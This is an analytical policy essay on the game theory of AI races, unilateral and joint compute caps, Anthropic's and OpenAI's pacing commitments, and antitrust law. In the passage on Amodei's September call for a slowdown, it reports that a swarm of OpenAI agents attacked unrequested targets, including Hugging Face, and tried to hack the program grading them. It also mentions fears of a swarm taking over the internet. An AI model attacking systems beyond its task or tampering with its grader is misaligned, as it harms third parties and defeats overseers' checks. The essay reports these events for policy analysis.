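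A country could also go first. Suppose A caps openly, in a way it cannot quickly reverse, and B then decides. If B's own *rL* is above 1, B will cap too. If A races, B will certainly race. Let *f* be the chance that B would follow A's example. Capping gives A 3*f* − (1 − *f*)*rL*, and racing gives it 1 − *rL*, so capping is better when *f* is at least 1/(3 + *rL*). With *rL* = 2, the threshold is only 20%, compared with 50% when the two sides choose at the same time. With these numbers, a unilateral cap can be a reasonable gamble, but only if B can see the cap and thinks the danger is serious enough to follow.

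### Where the simple game fails

Assurance is much harder to get with more than two players. Suppose there are five developers, a single racer is enough to cause the disaster, and capping still lowers each developer's payoff by one unit. With *rL* = 2, each developer needs to be at least 50% sure that all four others will cap. If those four decide independently, each has to be about 84% likely to cap. With ten developers, the figure is 93%. In practice, a cap that most developers kept would probably still reduce the risk somewhat, which is why some proposals take effect once enough actors join.

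The table also assumes that A and B would lose the same amounts, and that each gives up 1 by capping whether or not the other caps. A government might lose little by capping alongside its rival but a great deal by capping alone. Suppose A gives up *g* by capping if B caps, and *k* if B races. The condition for A to cap becomes *p* ≥ *k*/(*k* + *rL* − *g*), provided that *rL* is greater than *g*. With *g* = 1, *rL* = 2 and *k* = 3, A needs to be 75% sure that B will cap, and with *k* = 19 it needs to be 95% sure. A larger loss from capping alone therefore raises the assurance a country needs, but the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again only if *g*, the advantage a country gives up by capping alongside its rival, exceeds *rL*.

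Countries may also disagree about *r*. Suppose both put the loss from a disaster at 20, but A puts the probability at 10% and B at 4%. B's expected loss is 0.8, so B races even if it is certain that A will cap. A would be willing to cap alongside B, but if A knows B's estimate, it expects B to race and so races too. A government that takes the danger seriously will therefore cap only if it believes that the other government also takes it seriously.

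*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even actors who try to behave responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they find falling behind a rival intolerable.

Finally, the risk may depend on how many race. Let it be *r*₁ if one side races and *r*₂ if both do. A should then cap when

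*p* × *r*₁*L* + (1 − *p*)(*r*₂ − *r*₁)*L* ≥ 1.

The second term is the benefit of holding back when B races, which the simple table sets at zero. If one racer causes an expected loss of 0.5 and two cause a loss of 2, A should race if B caps and cap if B races. Game theorists call this "chicken". If one racer causes a loss of 1.5 and two cause a loss of 3, A should cap whatever B does. A unilateral cap therefore makes most sense to people who think each additional racer adds a lot of danger.

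### What formal models of AI races have found

Players in the main models choose how careful to be, how fast to develop AI, or whether to stop, but none of these models includes a compute cap.

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, and at *e* = 1 another team's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

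When *μ* is small, cutting corners can easily decide the race, and teams take more risks. The table uses the model's formulas to show how the probability of disaster at *μ* = 2 depends on what the teams know about capabilities.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
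| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so do fewer teams in most cases. Surprisingly, knowing about capabilities usually makes it more dangerous, because a leader who can see a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay in front. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take that risk. When both enmity and *μ* are low, however, it can be safer for everyone to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and *μ* is high.

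The information in the model is about how capable rivals are, and the teams have no agreement to keep, so this result is not by itself an argument against inspections. Inspections can show whether a rival is keeping its cap, and in an assurance game that knowledge makes restraint possible. But inspectors who count chips will also learn something about how capable the rival is. Reports that the race is very close could make a government more willing to take risks if the agreement ever broke down.

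*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes almost the same game as the one above. Two equal countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. The advantage from accelerating is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, which the report calls a coordination game.

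Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and *x* is 0.3. The advantage from accelerating is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the shared cost is 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but if it is 3.2, restraint is worthwhile for a country that is at least 50% sure the other will also show restraint.

In another version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably far off and both countries benefit more in the meantime from normal development than from a race, because a country that starts racing then has more to lose. This incentive weakens as AGI seems closer. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

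The model closest to the current debate about pacing is in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). It has two profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can choose any speed from a standstill to full speed and change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*.

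The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh sum up in one number, the effective hazard. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot keep pacing together, because each gains by racing ahead. If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. With *g* = ½, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

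Fudenberg and Koh's model makes acting alone look better for a leader than the simple table does. In their model the danger comes from the most advanced firm, so the leader reduces it by slowing down even if the follower doesn't. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader who slows until a racing rival catches up, and then races again, earns about 1.5% less than one who races throughout. Above the upper cut-off, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. A follower doesn't reduce the danger by slowing down while the leader is still racing.

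Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information than Armstrong and colleagues. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if each firm soon learns what the other has built internally. If the delay is long, a firm can secretly build a lead that its rival responds to too late to undo. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other and use it to punish cheating. An agreement that lasts for years looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model.

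### Which game the United States and China are in

Much of the writing on this question supports modelling the problem as an assurance game. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from a belief held by people who want to race, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, the paper argues, a race would make war between great powers, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely. States that put survival first should therefore prefer mutual restraint, which makes the race a "trust dilemma", the paper's term for an assurance game.

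Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, compare the situation to a stag hunt, another name for the same game. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong argue that one country's use of an AI model does not use it up for others, and that cooperation would bring commercial gains and prevent dangerous mistakes. Their argument is fair for trade in AI but weak for military power, where one country's advantage is the other's loss. To show that the game is a stag hunt, they would need to show that when a rival restrains itself, a country does better by doing the same than by racing. Large gains from cooperation are not enough to show this, because in the first table cooperation triples both sides' payoffs and racing is still dominant.

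Supporters of racing often reply that the winner takes all. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI might never catch up, so the temptation to break out of any agreement would be too strong. Hunter Ash argues that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because a country can build them without using them and can retaliate if attacked. In Ash's view, a country that loses the race to AGI cannot retaliate, so the chance of disaster would have to be well above 50% before both sides would hold back.

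In the post's model, a country that builds superintelligence either wins or destroys everyone. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose to the rival.

This is a good answer to Ash's figure of 50%, which is right only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. But it makes agreement sound easier than it is. Exactly at the 10% threshold, a country would need to be certain that its rival was holding back. At a 20% chance of disaster, it would need to be about 44% confident of this under the same model if losing is as bad as winning is good, and about 62% confident if losing is three times as bad. The winner-takes-all argument therefore mainly concerns how much assurance countries need. One commenter on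 *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also questions the ratios, since a leader might see fast AI progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

Analysts also disagree about whether a close race makes restraint more or less likely. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, a Lawfare article written after DeepSeek released R1, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that rough parity is a reason to race less. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. Some object that leads in AI have "momentum", with each step ahead worth more than the last. Goldstein and Salib reply that in such a race the first steps away from a tie are worth the least, and the other side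 can match them.

The footrace shows that two equal rivals should both want a truce, but not that either would keep it, because a runner who set off while the other stood still would win $50 million. The point about momentum is more useful here, since it suggests that a country would gain little at first by breaking a truce at parity.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, see most danger near parity, because that is when cutting corners is most likely to change who wins. In their model two states choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, and a moratorium. *C* is the cost of a catastrophe, in multiples of the value of winning safely. If the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give these results:

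| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Racing is the only equilibrium | Mutual pause is the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (parity) | *C* below about 1.6 | *C* above about 8.9 |
| 80% | *C* below about 2.9 | *C* above about 3.1 |

At parity, the states could end up either racing or pausing across a wide range, from 1.6 to 8.9, depending on whether they trust each other. With a moderate lead that range disappears, and between 2.9 and 3.1 the leader pauses while the laggard races. So an agreement can work between equals, as Goldstein and Salib argue, but equals can also easily end up racing, as Roussel and colleagues argue. Most estimates of the American lead are between four and nine months, but nobody knows what chance of winning that represents.

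Much also depends on whether the winner would take all. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He argues that it could not reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's weapons in a first strike or stop all of them in flight, and that nobody could test such a plan beforehand. If Fearon is right, a country that loses the race keeps its most important means of defence, so it can accept a cap with less assurance that its rival will also hold back. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will still want to be almost certain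 of its rival's restraint before it accepts a cap.

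## Companies that limit themselves, and the legal obstacle to a joint cap

A company that limits itself alone takes a bigger risk than a country that does. If the United States capped its developers, most of their customers, staff and investors would stay in the country, and Washington could forbid the sale of surplus chips to China. A company can't stop its customers, staff or investors from moving to a rival, or stop the rival from buying chips. Its customers can switch to another model within months, and they have many to choose from. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cited nearly weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as a sign of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Engineers can leave too. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*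 (2026), Anthropic's competitors offer the best ones eight- or nine-figure salaries.

Rivals can also buy the chips that a company gives up. Suppose two companies each have 10 units of compute and one cuts its share to 6. If nobody uses the other 4 units, the rival has about 1.7 times as much compute. If the rival buys them, it has 14 units, or about 2.3 times as much. Total compute is still 20 units, so the cap has only moved compute from the more careful company to the less careful one. The first company could prevent this by paying for the chips and leaving them idle, but few investors would tolerate that for long. Its losses would also tend to grow, since the customers it could no longer serve would help pay for its rivals' next chips.

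### What Anthropic has promised and done

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up, even if it had to stop alone. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. *The Voluntary Brake*, an essay on the new version, describes a shift from a unilateral hard stop to a more flexible system of roadmaps and reports. The policy still provides for delays while Anthropic is ahead, until there is a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but Anthropic may continue once its lead is gone.

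Anthropic argues against stopping alone because somebody less careful would take its place. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's research institute wrote in June that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. The institute added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This may well be true, but any developer can make the same argument, and Felstead points out that if each one believes it is more careful than the others, each concludes that it should keep going.

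*The Voluntary Brake* compares a developer to a pilot who has an unresolved fault on the checklist while investors watch and a rival is already in the air. Even if the pilot is sincere, that matters less than whether anyone outside the cockpit can stop the flight. The February change supports this point, because Anthropic was able to remove a limit it had set for itself.

By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown. His reasons were AI's growing role in its own development and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

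*We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

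Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but left the slowdown to the joint steps. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

On 30 November Anthropic went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. It also announced steps Anthropic was taking alone. The company delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and it moved more than 100 technical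 staff from advancing the frontier to safety work. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if security and safety are not good enough by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (Radar Digital, 2026) calls this wait experimental and contrasts it with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

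None of these steps is a compute cap. Anthropic can still buy or rent as many chips as it can pay for, and during the delay it can use them for experiments or for serving customers. The steps are also much less of a burden than a cap would be.

| Step | Likely cost to a company that acts alone |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Some confidentiality and the risk of an embarrassing report, but little speed |
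| 14-day wait | Two weeks of research with the older model each time a new one is ready |
| Six-week delay | A later next model, though the chips and staff can do other work in the meantime |
| Compute cap, for comparison | Research speed and revenue for as long as the cap lasts, while rivals can buy the chips |

An example with invented numbers shows why a company might wait 14 days by itself but want 90 days in law. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days, and each model makes its research 20% faster than the previous one. Waiting 14 days to use each new model lowers its average research speed by about 3%. A 60-day wait lowers it by 11%, and a 90-day wait by 17%, because the developer is then always working with the older model. A company could probably survive a 3% loss alone, but a loss of 11% or 17% would soon put it behind a rival that didn't wait.

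Six weeks is about a sixth to a third of the usual estimates of the American lead over China, so the United States could delay that long and still be ahead. A single company that did so might lose first place to another American developer.

### Whether rivals copy good practice

Amodei thinks a company can do some good by acting alone, because its rivals will copy it. He calls this the "race to the top". Hiring is his main example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

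Much of the evidence is Amodei's own account. He also wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that other developers had come to accept positions Anthropic had advocated. Other sources offer a little support. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, the first exercise of its kind. By late November 2026, a White House accord had recommended something like embedded evaluators for the whole industry, weeks after Anthropic had accepted them on its own.

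But companies give up little by adopting these practices. The joint evaluation covered only models that were already public, and evaluators do not by themselves slow anyone down. There is less reason to expect rivals to copy a larger sacrifice. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. The letter is not quite a test of Amodei's claim, because no developer set an example for others to follow. Whether any competitor matches Anthropic's six-week delay would be a better test, but it is too early to tell.

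A compute cap would be about the hardest practice to spread in this way. Suppose a developer learns that it has lost some good job candidates because a competitor has capped its compute. It could win them back by capping its own, but it would lose research speed and customers. Or it could buy the competitor's surplus chips and use the extra revenue to pay its engineers more. Many companies would surely choose the second option.

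Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy. The leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, but by staying in the lead it also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races at once, one to adopt better safety practices and one to build superintelligence. If even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes, the improvement in safety practices doesn't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in front, though with less effect, which makes it harder to justify racing for the lead in order to set one.

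Mowshowitz also suspects that candidates sometimes praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters for recruitment. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei's worries are sincere. But he thinks they come second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. He thinks all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. The February policy change makes that prediction quite plausible.

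Karpf's most specific criticism is of the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf argues that evaluators who are paid well by people who depend on Anthropic's money will not be independent, and that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. He thinks the result would look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, than like modern bank supervision.

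These are good reasons not to rely on evaluators whom a company can invite and dismiss. They would apply equally to a private auditor counting a company's chips under a voluntary cap. Karpf's broader complaint, that Amodei asks the government to require only what Anthropic already does, has become less convincing since November. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would restrict Anthropic far more than the 14 days it has chosen for itself.

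### Why companies cannot simply agree on a cap

If a developer would lose too much by acting alone and its rivals won't follow, the leading developers could agree to cap their compute together. In the United States, such an agreement could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's basic antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. A joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead warns that a court might well treat it as a limit on output.

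A compute cap limits an input, but that might not make it much easier to defend legally. Developers also use their chips to serve customers, so agreeing to have fewer would leave them with less AI to sell, and prices might rise. Chip makers and cloud companies could complain that their customers had agreed to buy less. A share cap might look even worse, because competitors who settle each other's shares of compute come close to dividing up the market. A cap is also harder to defend than a pause that begins when a test finds a dangerous capability, because the pause has a specific cause and an end, while the cap applies all the time, whether or not anyone has found a danger.

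The companies would argue that they were acting for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the market. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and could have to pay three times the damage it had caused.

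The legal risk of a joint cap depends heavily on its design, as an older proposal for "coordinated pausing" illustrates. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had dealt with the danger. Felstead assesses the legal risk of several versions of this proposal, each of which has a rough equivalent for compute.

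| Version | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead | Equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement | Each announces its own cap |
| Each makes a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but still works like a joint restraint | Each lets the same auditor count its chips and enforce a limit |
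| Developers sign a pausing agreement | High, possibly illegal per se | Developers sign a common cap |

An effective pause needs firm commitments, verification and penalties, all of which help to prove that the companies made an agreement. In an assurance game, each developer wants evidence that the others will hold back, and an antitrust plaintiff can use that same evidence against the developers.

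OpenAI's charter says that if a careful, "value-aligned" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and assist it. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) points out that assisting the other project would presumably require that project's consent, so carrying out the promise might count as an agreement with a competitor to restrict output.

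The first lawsuit over pacing came within days of Amodei's September essay. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not wait for an exemption. The day after that, another OpenAI executive confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

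The plaintiffs describe this as a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that the companies' request for a waiver shows they knew they were coordinating, but do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. A court may reject these allegations and find that the companies only expressed similar opinions. Even so, any developer that announces a cap on condition that its rivals join could face a similar claim, since a plaintiff could call the announcement an offer and the rivals' replies an acceptance.

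### Exemptions and guidance

Congress has relaxed antitrust law for some cooperation, but none of the exceptions clearly covers a joint cap. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act directs courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual harm, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions with a demonstrable link to a safety risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and regular review. A cap lasting several years would be hard to fit within such an amendment. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets competitors share information about cyber threats. A similar law for AI could help developers warn each other about dangerous models, but it would not let them agree on how many chips each may have.

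The enforcement agencies could also explain what they would tolerate. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked for protection for safety work. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which it gives its view of a specific plan in advance. But state attorneys general do not have to follow federal enforcement policy, and private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* could still sue.

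The companies have asked for a broad antitrust exemption as well as guidance. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The *Buist* plaintiffs noted in their September complaint that Congress had still not enacted an exemption. That month Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from a different political position, call the request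 a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

It is reasonable to be suspicious of an exemption that lets the largest companies write their own rules. But a per-entity cap would be a strange way to keep out competitors, since it restrains the largest companies first and lets smaller ones grow until they reach it. The leaders could still benefit if they set the cap at their own current size, because then no challenger could outgrow them.

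Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption as well. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of experts how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow the release of new capabilities for safety, hardly any wanted Congress to write one. The most common answer was that ordinary antitrust analysis, with some guidance from the agencies, would be enough. One respondent noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh competition against other goals. Ordinary analysis leaves room for joint testing and shared warnings about incidents, but probably not for a common limit on compute.

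### A cap set by government

A law that capped every developer's compute would avoid the antitrust problem, because Section 1 applies to agreements and obeying a law is not an agreement with competitors. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution for a mandatory pause, and the same reasoning applies to a cap. But the *Buist* plaintiffs stress that no agency had compelled the companies to slow down, so an accord that officials merely encouraged might give little protection.

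A law would also remove most of the disadvantages of acting alone, except against Chinese rivals, and would prevent developers from dropping their commitments under competitive pressure, as Anthropic did in February. OpenAI, too, argued in June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Congress would probably have to pass a new law for this. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that no American statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or limits on capability. A president might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this law does not authorise peacetime tariffs, which suggests that the Court would read it narrowly. A president might also try the Defense Production Act, which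 lets the government allocate scarce goods. According to the same reader, nobody has used either law to slow down a technology.

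## Conditional commitments: limits that depend on what rivals do

An American law can hold OpenAI and Anthropic to the same limit, but it has no force over a laboratory in Beijing. One response is a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back if rivals do too. Several chief executives have offered some version of this, usually without the details that would determine whether the limit ever took effect.

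### What such a promise has to contain

A complete conditional commitment states who is making it, what limit they accept, on what condition, who judges whether the condition is met, and when the limit takes effect. For a compute cap, it might read: "Company A will use no more than 1.5 million H100-equivalents, starting 30 days after auditor E confirms that companies B, C and D have signed the same pledge." Without the names, A can always point to one more rival that has not joined. Without the auditor, A decides for itself whether the condition is met. Without a starting date, A could accept that the condition is met and still take two years to comply.

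The condition itself can work in four ways.

| Promise | What the promiser does at first | What changes that |
|---|---|---|
| "I will if you will" | Carries on as before | Rivals accept the same limit |
| "I will now, unless you do not follow" | Accepts the limit | Rivals miss a deadline, and the limit lapses |
| "I will match whatever you accept" | Carries on as before | Rivals choose a limit, which then applies to both sides |
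| "I will stop if it becomes dangerous" | Carries on as before | A test or an incident shows danger, whatever rivals are doing |

A promiser who starts now takes the largest risk, but a deadline makes that risk much smaller. In the assurance game with an expected shared loss of 2, A needed a 20% chance that B would follow before an irreversible cap was worthwhile. Suppose instead that A caps for the first tenth of the period and goes back to racing if B has not joined by then. If payoffs build up evenly over time, A gets 2.5 if B joins at the deadline, −1.1 if B doesn't, and −1 if A never tries. The trial is worthwhile if B is at least about 3% likely to follow. However, B might be less likely to follow a cap it can wait out than an irreversible one. A also has to be able to recover what it gave up, which is much harder if it sold its chips than if it left them idle.

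A promise to match a rival's limit lets the rival set the limit. Suppose A's largest developer has 20 units of compute and B's has 5. If B accepts a limit of 5, it gives up nothing and A has to give up 15. If B accepts a limit of 30, neither gives up anything. So a promise to match needs to bound the limits the rival may choose and define matching, since an equal limit and an equal percentage cut are very different here.

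### Limits triggered by danger

A limit can also be conditional on how dangerous a model is. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" for models trained with more compute than a threshold set by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Thresholds in the proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The institutes would examine these models during development, and if they found an unacceptable risk, the country concerned would have to ensure that work on the model paused. None of the recommended provisions lets a country continue because a rival is ahead.

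Rivals still matter in deciding whether to join the treaty and who judges the models. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would need both the United States and China as members to be effective, so each country's decision to join depends on the other's, even though the pause itself depends on danger. Judging a model thoroughly requires access to its inner workings, which an institute may get only for models built in its own country. The institutes would therefore have to accept each other's results. If the American institute ordered a pause, the US government would want to believe that the Chinese institute would do the same to a Chinese model.

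The proposal also leaves unclear what happens when an institute cannot tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. The institute "should be convinced" that the model does not, but the duty to pause applies when it determines that the model does. Many models could fall between these two standards, because current tests cannot certify that a model is safe, as Britain's institute has warned. Whether development continues in those cases may matter more than the exact compute threshold.

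OpenAI carried out a pause of this kind in August 2026. It had preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and its agents had recently attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models intended for release. When the pause ended, smaller reinforcement learning runs went ahead, but the largest planned one was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never paused any part of its development over safety concerns before.

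OpenAI did not ask its competitors to do anything first. The episode is reasonable evidence that a developer will act alone when the danger comes from its own model and the delay lasts weeks. It is much weaker evidence about a compute cap, which would apply for years and before anyone had found a specific danger. OpenAI also judged its own evidence and could decide when to resume.

### What companies have promised

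The best-known promise by an AI company about a rival is still in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that was close to AGI. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

This promise depends on how far ahead a rival is and how careful it is. The rival does not have to slow down, and would presumably speed up if OpenAI kept the promise. Keeping it could still make a race safer by removing one competitor. But the charter names no judge, so OpenAI would have to conclude that a competitor was both trustworthy and about to win. Companies rarely think this of their competitors, and some founders start AI companies because they think the opposite.

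OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause, along with the limit on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. Altman (2026) left the clause out of *Our principles*, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The charter, including the clause, was still on the company's website in June. The new principles contain a looser expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Altman did not specify what would trigger this or who would decide, and he did not commit OpenAI to stopping if the other efforts refused.

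Other clauses let a company loosen its precautions because of what a rival does. Anthropic's policy since February 2026, which ties delays to being ahead, works partly in this way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version from April 2025, has a more explicit release clause. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first "rigorously confirm" what has happened, and it has set itself these conditions:

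- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly;
- its safeguards must stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and it must share information to support that claim.

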